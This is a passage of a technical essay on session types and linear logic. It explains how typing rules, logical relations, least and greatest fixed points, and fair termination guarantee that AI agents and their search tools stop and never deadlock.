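Five of the seven messages travel along x, which matches the earlier count of 3n + 2 for n = 1. The other two come from reading the blank query and the blank result. At the end, no cuts remain, only the tool's report that it has finished. Each message on x removes one connective from the type of x, a fact the termination proof uses.

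Many other agents have type L_1. The shortest is `x.done; close x`. An agent that tries a second lookup fails the type check, because after the first lookup x has type L_0, which has no `call` label. These agents all have their choices written into their code, unlike an agent that asks a language model what to do next.

### Why neither party can leave early

The rule 1R stops a process from closing while it still holds a channel, because it requires an empty list to the left of ⊢. *Parallel Complexity Analysis with Temporal Session Types* (2018) states that a process of type 1 may not use any channels. This restriction comes from linearity, because if the process closed while holding a channel, nothing would be left to use that channel.

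Consider a tool that takes the query and then quits:

case x {call ⇒ x(q). wait q; close z, done ⇒ wait x; close z}

When the tool reaches close z in the first branch, it still holds x, which has type Result ⊸ L_0, so 1R doesn't apply. No other rule lets the tool discard x. It can only use up x by sending the result, waiting for done and then waiting for the closing signal, as its protocol with the agent requires.

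The agent also fails the check if it closes the channel right after sending the query, because close x requires x to have type 1, and at that point x has type Result ⊸ L_0. A tool that sends a result without reading the query fails because it never uses q. A tool also can't give x to two helpers so that either can answer, because the rules for running two processes side by side divide the channels between them.

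Only ! relaxes this, by letting a client call a service of type !A any number of times, or never. Each call starts a fresh copy of the service. The service may not hold any linear channel, because copying the service would copy the channel too. So a search tool that depends on one open database session can't be a reusable service. It could be one if the database were itself a reusable service and the tool opened a new session with it for every request.

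### Why a single channel cannot deadlock

Caires and colleagues give an example of a deadlock on two channels that also applies to the search tool that waits for an access token. Suppose the agent sends the query on x and then the token on y, while the tool receives the token on y and then the query on x. In their system a sender waits until the receiver is ready, so neither can proceed. The types on each channel match, and older session type systems accept the program.

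Linear logic rejects it, because a cut joins two processes by exactly one channel. The argument for why this is enough, setting aside reusable services for now, starts with any system of n processes that the rules accept and whose only channel to the outside is z, of type 1. Joining the processes took n − 1 cuts, so there are n − 1 private channels. Each process is about to act on one of the channels it holds.

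If one of the processes is about to close z, then by 1R it holds no other channel. No other process is connected to it, so it must be the only one left, and the system has finished. Otherwise, all n processes are about to act on n − 1 private channels, so at least two must be about to act on the same one, from opposite ends. Since the channel has the same type in both, one is about to send what the other is about to receive, and the message goes through.

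With an agent and a tool, n is 2 and there is only one channel to pick. The stuck example has two processes and two channels, so each process can pick a different channel.

After a process sends a channel, there is still one channel fewer than there are processes. The tool holds both q and x once the query arrives, but ⊗R splits the sender at the same moment into two processes that share no channel. One handles q and the other continues with x. The system has therefore gained one process and one channel, which leaves the difference unchanged.

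van den Heuvel and Pérez prove the general result: a closed system that can't take another step has nothing left to do except close its last channel. The theorem of Caires and colleagues allows for one other ending, in which some reusable services are still waiting for customers. A search service that nobody is calling isn't deadlocked.

The rules also reject some harmless programs. If the tool received the query first and the token second, both messages would go through, but the rules would still reject the program because the two processes share two channels. Caires and colleagues point out that one can merge the two channels into one, which the rules accept. Merging is not very difficult for one agent and one tool, but it may not suit a ring of several agents.

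Others have tried to loosen the rule itself. Montesi and Peressotti (2021) criticise the early systems for having no rule that runs two processes in parallel without also connecting them, since cut always does both. Their system separates the two steps by tracking which groups of channels are independent. Acclavio, Manara and Montesi (2025), in *Formulas as Processes, Deadlock-Freedom as Choreographies*, go further and suggest that Curry-Howard may be the wrong way to understand concurrent programs. They treat processes as formulas instead of proofs, and can recognise some safe programs with circular connections that the earlier logical systems couldn't handle.

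### The intuitionistic and the classical version

The rules above follow Caires and Pfenning, who use intuitionistic linear logic. Wadler uses classical linear logic, in which statements have only one side:

P ⊢ x_1 : A_1, …, x_n : A_n

Here no channel is special. There are no providers and clients, and each connective needs one rule instead of two. A cut joins a process that follows A on x to one that follows the dual of A, written A^⊥. For receiving, Wadler uses the connective ⅋ ("par") instead of ⊸. The two are closely related, since A ⊸ B is the same as A^⊥ ⅋ B. The dual of 1 is ⊥, which means waiting for the channel to close. The tool's side of the lookup protocol therefore gets a type of its own:

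L_(n+1)^⊥ = &{call: Query^⊥ ⅋ (Result ⊗ L_n^⊥), done: ⊥}

Wadler thinks this is easier to use. In the intuitionistic version, two programmers might each write their half of a protocol as a provider, and a cut can't join two providers directly. Caires and colleagues have a partial answer. If a type contains no !, one can re-type its provider as a client of the dual type without changing the process. This works because closing a channel in their system requires no message, so it doesn't matter which side does it.

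In return, the intuitionistic version restricts what a process may do with a channel it has received. Such a channel always goes to the left of ⊢, so the receiver is its client. It can call a service on that channel but can't start offering one there. Caires and colleagues value this property, known as locality, because it suits systems spread over several machines. van den Heuvel and Pérez found that a process also can't send the closing signal on a channel it has received, because that channel is on the left. They also proved that the classical rules accept every process the intuitionistic rules accept, while the intuitionistic rules reject some that the classical rules accept.

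Some of the differences between the papers are only notation. Caires and colleagues write (νy)x⟨y⟩ for the output that Wadler writes as x[y]. Both papers have only two-way choices, labelled inl (left) and inr (right), so in the lookup protocol call would be inl and done would be inr. Both systems accept the agent and the tool above once they are rewritten in this notation and, for the system of Caires and colleagues, adjusted for silent closing.

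## Why does every well-typed process stop, and what does the theorem assume?

In *Linear Logical Relations and Observational Equivalences for Session-Based Concurrency*, Pérez, Caires and colleagues extend their 2012 paper and give the termination proof in full. The theorem itself takes one line:

If Γ; Δ ⊢ P :: (z : C), then P terminates.

This is the typing statement from the previous section with an added list, Γ, of the reusable services that P may call. All types are built from 1, ⊗, ⊸, ⊕, & and !, with no recursive constructor such as `rec`.

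A step is a message on a private channel, a call to a service, or the removal of a forwarder (a process that only relays messages between two channels). Code waiting behind a send or receive takes no steps.

The theorem covers single parties as well as whole systems, but it's nearly trivial for a single party. The lookup agent alone has no process at the other end of x, so it can't take a step and counts as terminated. The theorem is useful for νx.(Agent ∥ Tool), where every message between the two is a step.

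Pérez and colleagues accept that a whole system may be meant to run forever, but they want to rule out a participant that gets stuck in endless internal computation. For example, a client that runs code supplied by a server needs a guarantee that the code won't hang because of a bug or a deliberate attack.

### Without reusable services, the size of the program is a bound

A program that doesn't use ! runs each of its instructions at most once, because it can't return to an earlier line. Counting the rules in its typing proof therefore gives a bound on the number of messages.

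Every rule except cut corresponds to one instruction. A message passes when a right rule meets a left rule for the same connective, and the reduction removes both rules. If the message is a label, the reduction also removes the branches the sender didn't choose. Cut reduction generally produces cuts on smaller types, as van den Heuvel and Pérez note. The reduction for ⊗ replaces one cut with two, but it adds no other rules. Every message therefore removes at least two rules, not counting cuts.

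The agent for L_1 in the previous section has seven rules: one for each of its two labels, one for sending the query, one for receiving the result, and three for closing or waiting. The tool has ten, including two in the branch for an agent that sends done immediately, which makes 17 in total.

| Message | Rules removed | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 17 |
| label call | ⊕R, ⊕L and the two in the unused done branch | 13 |
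| query | ⊗R, ⊗L | 11 |
| q closes | 1R, 1L | 9 |
| result | ⊸R, ⊸L | 7 |
| r closes | 1R, 1L | 5 |
| label done | ⊕R, ⊕L | 3 |
| closing signal | 1R, 1L | 1 |

The one remaining rule is the tool's final report, close z. With 17 rules and at least two removed each time, the system could exchange at most eight messages. It exchanges seven, because the first label removes four rules. (In the system of Pérez and colleagues, closing is silent, so the same exchange takes four steps.)

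For larger n, the matching tool and an agent that uses all its lookups under L_n together have 12n + 5 rules and exchange 5n + 2 messages. For L_10, that gives 125 rules and a bound of 62 messages, of which 52 are actually exchanged. Removing a forwarder uses up only one rule, so in a program with forwarders the bound is the full number of rules instead of half.

Anyone can work out this bound from the code before it runs, whatever the queries and results contain. But a program that makes a thousand lookups must contain the lookup code a thousand times.

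### Reusable services break the count

The process !u(y).P is a reusable service. It waits on u, and whenever a client calls, it runs a copy of its body P on a new channel y. The client's call is written u[y].Q:

νu.(!u(y).P ∥ u[y].Q) → νu.(!u(y).P ∥ νy.(P ∥ Q))

The service is still there after the call, and now there is a second copy of P. If P has p rules, the call removes one rule and adds p, so the total never falls and usually grows.

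Calls can also multiply. Suppose u_0 does nothing except close its channel, and every later service calls the one before it twice:

!u_0(y). close y

!u_k(y). u_(k−1)[a]. u_(k−1)[b]. wait a; wait b; close y

One call to u_k leads to 2^(k+1) − 1 calls in total. A program with twenty such services and one client has 99 rules and makes 1,048,575 calls, which is also how many times the loop body D unfolds with a limit of 20. The types don't help with the count either, because every service in the chain provides a session of type 1, the smallest type.

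The chain stops because each service calls only the one below it. But in general, a service's code doesn't show which services it will call, because services can be sent over channels. For example, a service could receive another service v and call it, passing v itself as the argument. If a client passed this service to itself, the service would call itself forever, even though its code never mentions its own name. The type checker rejects the service because v would need a type B with B = !B ⊸ 1, and a finite type can't contain itself. Finite types therefore rule out this loop, but showing that they rule out every such loop requires a proof.

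A service can also call itself directly:

νu.(!u(y). u[w]. wait w; close y ∥ u[a]. wait a; close z)

For example, a search service could handle each query by rewording it and calling itself. Every copy makes another call before it answers, so none ever does. *Termination in Concurrency, Revisited* (Paulus, Pérez and Nantes-Sobrinho, 2023) uses a similar process as its example of a program that never stops. The paper shows that this process passes an older session type system by Vasco Vasconcelos, which checks the order of messages but not termination.

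In the linear-logic system, it fails at the cut rule for services:

If Γ; · ⊢ P :: (y : A) and Γ, u : A; Δ ⊢ Q :: (z : C), then Γ; Δ ⊢ νu.(!u(y).P ∥ Q) :: (z : C).

A process can call only the services on its list. The client Q has u on its list, but the body P doesn't, so P can't call u. Two services that call each other are also ruled out, because the first one the programmer introduces can't mention the second.

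### The proof by logical relations

We can't prove termination directly by showing that each part of a program terminates and then putting the parts together. The self-calling service is a counterexample. On its own, the service just waits, and the client has nobody to call, so both terminate, but they run forever when connected.

The proof therefore needs a stronger property than termination, one that survives when processes connect. Pérez and colleagues define it with logical relations, a method that had already worked well for functional programming languages. They first say what it means for a process to behave well at each type. A process that provides z and uses no other channels behaves well if it terminates and also meets the condition for the type of z:

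| Type of z | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | when it stops, nothing is left except services that nobody can call |
| A ⊸ B | after it receives a channel y, connecting it to any process that behaves well at A on y gives a process that behaves well at B |
| A ⊗ B | after it sends a channel y, it splits into a process that behaves well at A on y and a separate one that behaves well at B on z |
| ⊕{a: A, b: B} | whichever label it sends, it then behaves well at the type for that label |
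| &{a: A, b: B} | whichever label it receives, it then behaves well at the type for that label |
| !A | it is a service whose body behaves well at A |

Each row of the definition refers only to smaller types, so the definition isn't circular. Under it, if the lookup agent sends call, it must next send a query that behaves well. For any result it then receives that behaves well, the agent must behave well at L_0, where it can only send done and close.

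Most processes also use channels that other processes provide. Such a process is well-behaved if connecting it to well-behaved providers on all of those channels always gives a well-behaved process.

The next stage is to prove that every typed process is well-behaved, by induction on the typing proof, with one case for each of the 18 typing rules. The induction relies on two facts. First, a well-behaved process stays well-behaved after a step. Second, a typed process is well-behaved if every state it can reach in one step is well-behaved.

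The case for cut shows why the proof needs a stronger property than termination. Suppose P provides x at type A, and Q uses x. By induction, P is a well-behaved provider of A, and Q behaves well when connected to any such provider, so νx.(P ∥ Q) behaves well. If we knew only that P and Q each terminate, we couldn't conclude that they terminate when connected.

Calls to services work similarly. When a client calls u, it connects to a fresh copy of the service's body. That copy behaves well at A, and by induction the rest of the client behaves well with any such partner. This holds for every copy, so the proof doesn't depend on how many there are. The argument fails for the self-calling service, because proving that its body behaves well would require already knowing that the service does.

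The theorem now follows. Any typed process can be connected to well-behaved partners, which exist for every type in this system. The combined process is also well-behaved, so by definition it terminates, and therefore the original process does too.

This proof gives no limit on how long a run can take. For programs without !, the number of rules gives one. For programs with !, anyone who wants a limit in advance has to work it out separately.

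### From "can stop" to "must stop"

Pérez and colleagues introduce termination as the absence of infinite runs, but their formal definition is weaker and requires only that a way to finish always exists. Under this definition, a process terminates if it can't take a step, or if after any first step it can still reach a state where it stops. A process that can choose between repeating itself and stopping would meet the definition, even if it repeated itself forever.

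The two definitions agree for typed processes because of another result in the same paper. If a typed process P can step to either P_1 or P_2, then whichever step it takes first, it can still take the other, and both orders lead to the same state P_3.

It follows that if one run from P stops after n steps, every run does. For n = 0 there is nothing to show. Otherwise, let the stopping run go first to P_1 and another run go first to P_2. By induction, all runs from P_1 take n − 1 steps, so all runs from P_3 take n − 2. P_2 therefore has a run of n − 1 steps through P_3, and by induction all its runs have that length.

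So the formal definition is strong enough here, and the order in which messages pass doesn't affect how many there are. Pérez and colleagues also prove that the order can't affect the final result. Neither is guaranteed for an untyped party.

### Levels instead of logic

Yuxin Deng and Davide Sangiorgi published a different method in 2004 that gives each channel a number, called its level. The body of a service may send only on channels whose level is lower than the service's own.

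The weight of a process is a list of how many messages it still has to send at each level, starting with the highest. Messages in the body of a service don't count until a process calls it. A call removes one message at the service's level and adds messages only at lower levels.

Here are the weights for one call to u_2 in the chain above, counting only the calls to u_2, u_1 and u_0, in that order:

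(1,0,0) → (0,2,0) → (0,1,2) → (0,1,1) → (0,1,0) → (0,0,2) → (0,0,1) → (0,0,0)

The number of outstanding calls rises from one to three before it falls. But at every step, the first entry in the list that changes goes down, and a list of whole numbers can't keep decreasing this way forever. A service that calls itself can't be assigned a level, because that level would have to be lower than itself.

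Levels would be easy to use for agents that call each other. A developer could number the agents and let each one call only those with lower numbers. This rule would have prevented the eleven-day loop in which the two agents kept asking each other for clarification, at least if they asked by calling each other as services.

Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods by translating the processes that Vasconcelos's system accepts, some of which never stop, into a linear-logic system and a new weight-based system modelled on Deng and Sangiorgi's. The weight-based system accepts every process that the linear-logic one does, and some others.

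In their example of the difference, one process sends a channel to another, which starts offering a service on it. The first process then calls the service once. The system stops after these two messages, but the intuitionistic rules reject it because of locality, which limits what a process may do with a channel it has received. Wadler's classical rules accept a version of the example.

Levels differ from both versions of linear logic in how they treat an agent and tool that share two channels, one for the query and one for an access token. Levels accept both the harmless program, in which both sides use the channels in the same order, and the program that deadlocks.

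Paulus and colleagues conclude that linear logic is strictly weaker for enforcing termination, which is right for termination alone. But they also observe that no other type system for this kind of process guarantees all four of termination, deadlock freedom, conformance to the protocol, and a result that doesn't depend on the order of steps. Levels alone are therefore not enough for a vendor who wants to promise that lookups reach the end of the protocol.

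The comparison covers only the simplest of several systems that Deng and Sangiorgi proposed. It also leaves out labelled choices, which Paulus and colleagues consider inessential for termination, but the lookup protocol needs them.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Cut elimination is a much older theorem than any of these, but Gollamudi and colleagues point out that it proves programs stop only if a language's steps are cut reductions by definition. Languages with session types usually define their steps separately, so each needs its own proof of termination. Gollamudi and colleagues produced the first computer-checked logical-relations proof of termination for session types. Their definition of good behaviour also doesn't require a process to have a type.

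This allows for parties that nobody could type-check, such as a sensor or a program in another language. Yao, Iraci and colleagues (2024) developed a logical relation for protocols with timing constraints and tried it on a home air-quality system with a controller and several sensors. Zhang, Simkin and colleagues (2025) dropped the timing constraints, generalised the approach, and checked their results in Coq.

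Zhang and colleagues describe each party only by its states and the messages it can send or receive in each. One example is a four-state device of type (1 ⊕ 1) & (1 ⊕ 1), which receives one of two labels, replies with the other and closes. They prove by hand that the device behaves well at this type, and separately that every well-typed program in a small language behaves well at its own type. A system can combine well-typed programs with devices verified by hand.

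Their types are 1, ⊗, ⊸, ⊕ and &. These are enough for L_10, but not for a search service that any number of clients can call.

Their definition of good behaviour is also weaker than that of Pérez and colleagues, because it requires only that some run of the party reaches its next message, not that every run does. If the party could send either of two labels, only one has to lead to good behaviour. This makes no difference for the device, which never has more than one way to continue. But an agent that redrafts its query forever would pass, as long as it could have sent the query after any draft.

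Each untyped party also needs its own proof. Such a proof is manageable for a device with four states, but nobody has one for a language model.

### Six assumptions

Applied to an agent that uses real tools, the theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. Every party has passed the type checker. The proof connects a process only to partners that behave well. If a perfectly typed agent calls the search service that keeps calling itself, the exchange never ends. A language model hasn't passed any such check.
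2. No type is recursive. Good behaviour at one type depends on good behaviour at smaller types, so every type has to be finite. According to Balzer, Derakhshan and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Relations for Session-Typed Concurrency*, earlier logical relations for session types covered only languages in which every program terminates, and general recursion makes infinite runs possible. L_10 meets this condition and L doesn't.
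3. Every local computation returns. The processes in the theorem do nothing except communicate, so parsing a web page or generating a reply doesn't count as a step. If one of these hangs, the theorem doesn't apply. Liu's bound on agent loops has the same condition.
4. Messages arrive. In the system of Pérez and colleagues, sending and receiving are a single step, so a message has no chance to get lost. In the system of Balzer and colleagues, a message waits until the other side takes it, but it still can't disappear.
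5. No party crashes. None of the reductions deletes a process that still has work to do. If the search tool crashes after taking the query, the agent waits forever for its result. Like a lost message, this causes a deadlock, not an infinite run.
6. All traffic uses typed channels. Suppose an agent saves its unfinished tasks to a shared file, and a scheduler starts a new session for each task it finds there. Every session can follow L_10 and end properly while the agent as a whole never finishes, because no session type covers the file.

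## Does the guarantee survive protocols that repeat?

The termination theorem covers L_10 but not L, the lookup protocol without a limit, because L refers to itself. Practical session-typed languages often allow such protocols anyway, as Toninho, Caires and Pfenning (2014), in *Corecursion and Non-Divergence in Session Types*, point out. These languages treat a recursive type as equal to its own unfolding, and they let a process call itself by name. In linear-logic notation, the protocol is then

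L = ⊕{call: Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ L), done: 1}

Unfortunately, an agent that never stops also has this type:

Forever(x) = x.call; x[q].(close q ∥ x(r). wait r; Forever(x))

To check a recursive process, the type checker assumes the process has its declared type and then checks the body. Here the body sends `call`, sends a query, receives a result and continues as Forever, which by assumption provides L. That is what the `call` branch of L requires, so the checker accepts the definition. The agent never sends `done`, but no rule requires a process to use every label its type allows.

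The matching tool answers any number of calls:

Serve(x, z) = case x {call ⇒ x(q). wait q; x[r].(close r ∥ Serve(x, z)), done ⇒ wait x; close z}

If we connect the two, they exchange five messages (the label, the query, the result and two closing signals for the blank contents), and the system is back where it started. The size of the program no longer limits the length of the run, because every recursive call creates a new copy of the body.

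Deadlock freedom survives, since the argument for it counts processes and channels and never looks at the size of the types. Derakhshan and Pfenning (2020), in *Strong Progress for Session-Typed Processes in a Linear Metalogic with Circular Proofs*, state that typing guarantees progress even with recursive types and processes, but not that a process ever finishes or turns to the outside world. Here is an agent that does neither:

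Stall(x) = νy.(close y ∥ wait y; Stall(x))

Stall opens a session with a helper, which closes immediately, and then repeats. It also has type L, because it never uses x. The tool waits forever for its first label, but the system isn't deadlocked, because another step is always possible. An agent that keeps consulting a second agent before its first search would behave like this.

There are at least four ways to repair the guarantee. They differ in which protocols they exclude and which party must ensure that the conversation ends.

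### Counting the rounds in the type

The simplest repair is to go back to L_n. Forever doesn't have type L_n for any n, because L_n runs out of `call` labels after n lookups. Recursion is still possible if the agent carries the number along and lowers it at every call:

Search_0(x) = x.done; close x

Search_(n+1)(x) = x.call; x[q].(close q ∥ x(r). wait r; Search_n(x))

The type removes the option of another call, so the agent doesn't have to choose to stop. In systems with subtyping, a process may accept more labels than its partner will ever send, so Serve works for every n and the tool doesn't need to count calls.

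Someone still has to choose n before seeing any results. Raising n to 1,000 makes the agent less likely to have to give up early, but the type then allows a run of 5,002 messages, counting the closing signals for blank queries and results.

### Letting one party choose the number

A recursive type is defined by an equation that can have more than one solution. The least solution, written μ, contains only conversations that end after finitely many rounds. The greatest solution, written ν, also contains those that go on forever. For example, a process of type μX.⊕{succ: X, zero: 1} represents a whole number. The process for three sends `succ` three times and then `zero`. With ν instead of μ, the type would also include a process that sends `succ` forever.

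Lindley and Morris (2016), in *Talking Bananas*, build a terminating language around this distinction. In their approach, the lookup protocol could be

L_μ = μX. ⊕{call: Query ⊗ (Result ⊸ X), done: 1}

An agent of this type either sends `done` or makes one lookup and then continues as an agent that has already been built. The construction therefore has to start with an agent that only sends `done`. Forever can't be built because it never reaches `done`.

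The number of lookups can depend on an earlier result. If the first result shows that a site has 37 pages, the agent can look up each of them, because it can count down from 37. But it can't keep searching until it finds the right museum, because it doesn't know in advance how many searches that will take.

The tool's side uses a fold, a standard way to write recursion over finite data. The programmer specifies what to do on `done` and what to do on one `call`, given a way to handle the rest, and the language supplies the loop. Addition can be defined the same way by recursion on a whole number, but here the recursion is on the conversation. Like a reusable service, a fold can't hold a linear channel, so a tool with one open database session would have to pass that session from each round to the next as part of its state.

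The fold stops because the agent ends the conversation. So the tool only has to answer every call, while the agent has to send `done` eventually. Serve is easy to verify only because the agent has this harder obligation. If the agent is written by hand, a type checker can verify from the code that it meets the obligation. If a language model picks the labels, the checker can't verify this, because no type checker can analyze the model.

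We could try to shift the duty by giving the agent the greatest solution instead. Forever would then be legal, and the tool would have to end the conversation. But L gives the tool no label for doing so, which means that no tool could have the matching type. The protocol itself has to change:

M = νX. ⊕{call: Query ⊗ &{result: Result ⊸ X, closed: 1}, done: 1}

After each query, the tool now chooses between sending a result and sending `closed`. A tool that counts down from ten and then sends `closed` passes the check. It can safely serve an agent that would otherwise keep calling forever, because a few lines of ordinary code in the tool end the session.

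This follows a general pattern that Lindley and Morris describe. With a least solution, the producer of a sequence chooses its length, and with a greatest solution the consumer does. In one of their examples, a process offers all the whole numbers in order, and its client reads two of them and then closes the channel. The disadvantage for an agent is that the tool may close the channel before the agent has found anything.

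Ordinary recursion, as in L, in effect treats the two solutions as the same. Lindley and Morris observe that this allows communication that never terminates, although it preserves deadlock freedom. This happens with Forever and Serve because the agent is legal under the greatest solution, the tool is legal under the least, and each relies on the other to stop. *A Logical Account of Subtyping for Session Types* (2023) makes the related point that a process with the least type can safely replace one with the greatest, but allowing the reverse would destroy termination.

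### Loops that pass a test

Most programmers would rather write a loop than a fold, but type-checking a loop produces a circular proof. The check of Forever's body, for example, ends by assuming the very thing to be proved. Such reasoning is only sometimes sound, so the type checker needs a test for when it is. *Circular Proofs as Session-Typed Processes* (2019) gives conditions under which recursive processes correspond to valid circular proofs, once least and greatest solutions are distinguished.

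Roughly, every trip around a loop must do at least one of two things. It can read another round of a least type on a channel that the process uses, in which case it gets closer to an end that the other party has promised. Or it can provide another round of a greatest type on its own channel, in which case its client gets another chance to stop. Here is the test applied to the three loops above, with the least version of L:

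| Process | What happens on each trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | reads another round of the least type | accepted |
| Forever | provides another round of the least type | rejected |
| Stall | neither reads nor provides anything on x | rejected |

With the greatest version of L, the test accepts Forever and rejects Serve. Stall fails either way.

Derakhshan and Pfenning prove that processes that pass have strong progress: after finitely many steps, a process either finishes or tries to communicate with the outside. The proof covers processes that provide one channel and use at most one other. The lookup protocol meets this restriction if queries and results are plain labels. Even this small fragment can simulate any Turing machine, so by the halting problem no test that always returns an answer can accept exactly the programs with strong progress.

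Searching until the agent finds the right page is one of the harmless loops that can fail the type check. *sMALL CaPS* (Dagnino and Padovani, 2023) illustrates the problem with a slot machine. The player decides how many games to play, and the machine determines which ones the player wins. If the player continues until the first win and the machine lets the player win every other game, the session always ends. Yet the least solution rejects this player, who has set no limit in advance, and the greatest solution rejects the machine, which has no way to end the session.

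Their logic, sMALL, therefore drops the distinction between least and greatest fixed points. Types and proofs may be infinite, but every process needs a measure, a finite number that bounds how many steps it can still cause. Sending a label, a channel or a closing signal uses one unit of the measure, and receiving uses none. If a process waits for a label, all its branches must have the same measure, because any of them may run, depending on the label.

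These rules reject Forever, whose measure would have to be larger than itself. They also reject Serve at first, because it sends a result in every round. To fix this, sMALL lets one party transfer some of its measure to the other. Padovani and Zavattaro (2025), in *Fair Termination of Asynchronous Binary Sessions*, simplify the bookkeeping by putting a price on each label, which the sender pays and the receiver can spend. If `call` has a price of 2 and `done` is free, the accounts look like this:

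| | Agent that makes k lookups | Serve |
|---|---|---|
| Received per lookup | 0 | 2 |
| Spent per lookup | 5 (label 1, price 2, query 1, closing the query 1) | 2 (result 1, closing the result 1) |
| Spent at the end | 2 (`done` 1, closing x 1) | 1 (closing z) |
| Measure | 5k + 2 | 1 |

Together they have a measure of 5k + 3 and exchange 5k + 2 messages. The extra unit is for the tool's final report, which nothing in the system reads. For ten lookups, the bound is 53, compared with 62 from counting the rules in the proof. In sMALL, each transfer counts as a step, so the figures are slightly higher. Forever would need a measure m with m = m + 5, which no finite number satisfies.

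The side that has to stop depends on which way the units move. In the slot-machine example, the player gives the machine 5 units with each game, and the machine has to return 7 after each loss. Including the two steps needed to report the loss and return the units, each loss uses 9 of the machine's units. The machine doesn't have enough units to make the player lose forever, so the checker accepts a player who continues until the first win.

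A search agent could be just as persistent if the search tool's code guaranteed that the tool would eventually return the right page. But a web search can't guarantee this, because the page might not exist. Dagnino and Padovani also concede that the annotations make protocols harder to understand and that there is usually more than one way to place them.

### Fair termination

The last repair accepts that an infinite run may be possible, as long as it is unrealistic. Consider an agent whose code leaves the choice open:

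Undecided(x) = (x.call; x[q].(close q ∥ x(r). wait r; Undecided(x))) or (x.done; close x)

This agent can run forever by picking `call` every time, so the previous tests would reject it, even though it could stop before any lookup.

In *Fair Termination of Binary Sessions*, Ciccone and Padovani (2022) call a session fairly terminating if all its fair runs are finite. They use strong fairness, which means that a process with infinitely many opportunities to make a choice makes that choice infinitely often. Undecided gets another opportunity to send `done` after every lookup, so in a fair run it eventually sends it. Forever never gets that opportunity, so its infinite run is fair and it doesn't fairly terminate.

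Padovani and Zavattaro's fairness assumption excludes even more runs. A run is unfair if it never ends even though the process could still have terminated from infinitely many points along it. Under this definition, a process is fairly terminating exactly when it can terminate from every state it can reach, a condition that can be stated without reference to fairness.

Sikaroudi's Concordat applies the same requirement to a protocol. Here the program must meet the requirement, so Forever fails even though its protocol, L, passes.

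Pérez and colleagues define termination in almost the same way, but in their system a process that can stop must stop. Undecided can stop but doesn't have to, since one of its choices leads to the end and the other leads back to the start. Padovani and Zavattaro prove that every well-typed program without open choices terminates, even without assuming fairness.

The type system of Ciccone and Padovani checks that a process can finish with a finite amount of work, which involves three conditions:

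- The code has a finite path to the end. Forever has none.
- The process needs to open only finitely many new sessions to finish. Suppose two agents hold a short session, and whichever label passes between them, one agent closes and the other starts the whole exchange again. Each session ends, but there is always another one.
- The process needs to narrow its choices only finitely many times. An agent may reasonably skip the option of `done` in one round, because the full choice comes back in the next. An agent that skips it in every round is just Forever.

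Padovani and Zavattaro use measures instead. At an open choice, their checker can count only the branch with the smaller measure, plus one for making the choice. With the values above, the measure m of Undecided has to satisfy m = 1 + min(5 + m, 2), so m is 3. This number bounds the shortest way to finish, but the agent's choices can make the actual run arbitrarily long.

A session can run forever even if each party's protocol has an ending. Suppose a search tool may label each result `hit` or `miss`, and the agent searches until it gets a `hit`. If someone replaces the tool with one that always sends `miss`, the agent never stops. The new tool still closes properly if the agent sends `done`, and ordinary subtyping allows the replacement because the new tool sends only one of the two original labels. Ciccone and Padovani use a stricter kind of subtyping that forbids such replacements. Their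 own example is a random bit generator that sends only zeros.

They also say that fairness remains an assumption, which neither a type system nor a scheduler can guarantee, because it concerns how a process makes its internal choices. For Undecided, this means the checker has confirmed only that the agent could stop after every lookup. The agent is again responsible for stopping, but this check doesn't establish that it will, whereas a least type requires a proof from the code. Whether the fairness assumption suits a learned agent is a separate question.

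In return, fair termination can handle some conversations that are hard to put into strict order. Agents often request several tool calls at once, as in the third turn of Anthropic's bug-fixing example. Padovani and Zavattaro study a similar case, in which a server sends an arbitrary number of tasks to a worker, says stop, and only then reads the results. The worker replies to each task as soon as it arrives, before the server starts reading, but this does no harm if messages can wait in a buffer.

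Their type system accepts this pair and guarantees that no result stays unread, assuming that the server eventually stops sending tasks. Otherwise, results could pile up indefinitely. But with buffered messages, no algorithm can decide for every pair of session types whether the two fit together. It is still possible to prove from the definitions that particular pairs do, including this one.

### An assistant that is never meant to stop

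Some agents should keep going. A company might want a support assistant that answers questions for as long as the company exists, with the protocol

E = Question ⊸ (Answer ⊗ E)

Counting rounds would force the conversation to have a last question. No assistant can implement the least fixed point of E, because E has no ending to serve as a base case. An assistant can implement the greatest fixed point, but then the customer would have to end the conversation, and E has no label for that. Fair termination doesn't help either, since it requires every conversation to have a reachable end. In Padovani and Zavattaro's system, no well-typed process follows a protocol that never allows the conversation to end.

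The easiest solution is to add a label that lets the customer leave. The assistant can then offer unlimited answers, and the customer is responsible for stopping. Another option is to make the assistant a reusable service that starts a new, finite session for every customer, which the original theorem already covers. But Toninho and colleagues note that such copies can't express behaviour that depends on a changing state, so this wouldn't work for an assistant that uses what it learned in one conversation in the next.

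Their own system allows protocols that run forever and requires only that a process take finitely many internal steps between one visible action and the next. For example, a service can turn an endless stream of tweets into an endless stream of trends, while a client prints each trend as it arrives.

Checking that a loop communicates with the outside in every round isn't enough to guarantee this. Toninho and colleagues give an example of a process that receives a number, starts a copy of itself on a new private channel and sends the copy a number. Each copy does the same, so after one message from outside, the process is busy forever and never receives another. The type checker rejects it because a process in this system may not interact with its own recursive call. A similar process that sends its numbers to the outside instead passes the check.

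For the support assistant, the guarantee would mean that every question gets an answer after finitely many steps, if everything the assistant relies on has also passed the check. The total number of steps has no limit, because customers can keep asking questions.

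## Does the guarantee survive an agent whose choices are random or learned?

Most of the agents so far have had their choices written into their code. The exception is Undecided, whose code allows either `call` or `done` before every lookup. An agent built on a language model resembles Undecided, except that the model usually draws its choice at random, with probabilities that depend on the conversation so far.

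For a protocol without recursion, termination doesn't depend on where the choice comes from. Suppose the harness has a channel m to the model, and the model sends `call` or `done` on it and then closes it. (Models sometimes write something else entirely, which is a separate problem.) Here is a harness for L_1, where Agent is the earlier agent that makes one lookup:

Ask = case m {call ⇒ wait m; Agent, done ⇒ wait m; x.done; close x}

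The checker requires both branches to provide L_1 on x, and both do, so the termination proof covers Ask whichever label arrives. For a party of type ⊕{call: 1, done: 1}, the proof requires only that the party behave well after whichever label it sends. A party that chooses by coin flip or with a large neural network meets this condition if it sends one of the two labels and closes.

The program can also contain the choice. If P and Q have the same type and use the same channels, a checker can accept "P or Q" at that type. Making the choice deletes one branch, which shrinks the program, so without reusable services the program's size still limits the length of the run. An agent that tosses a coin before every lookup still can't exceed the 52 messages of L_10.

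Without open choices, all runs of a typed program have the same length, so a proof that some run ends also shows that every run ends. This no longer holds once a program contains open choices, because its runs can differ in length. The coin-tossing agent, for example, might finish after 2 messages or after 52.

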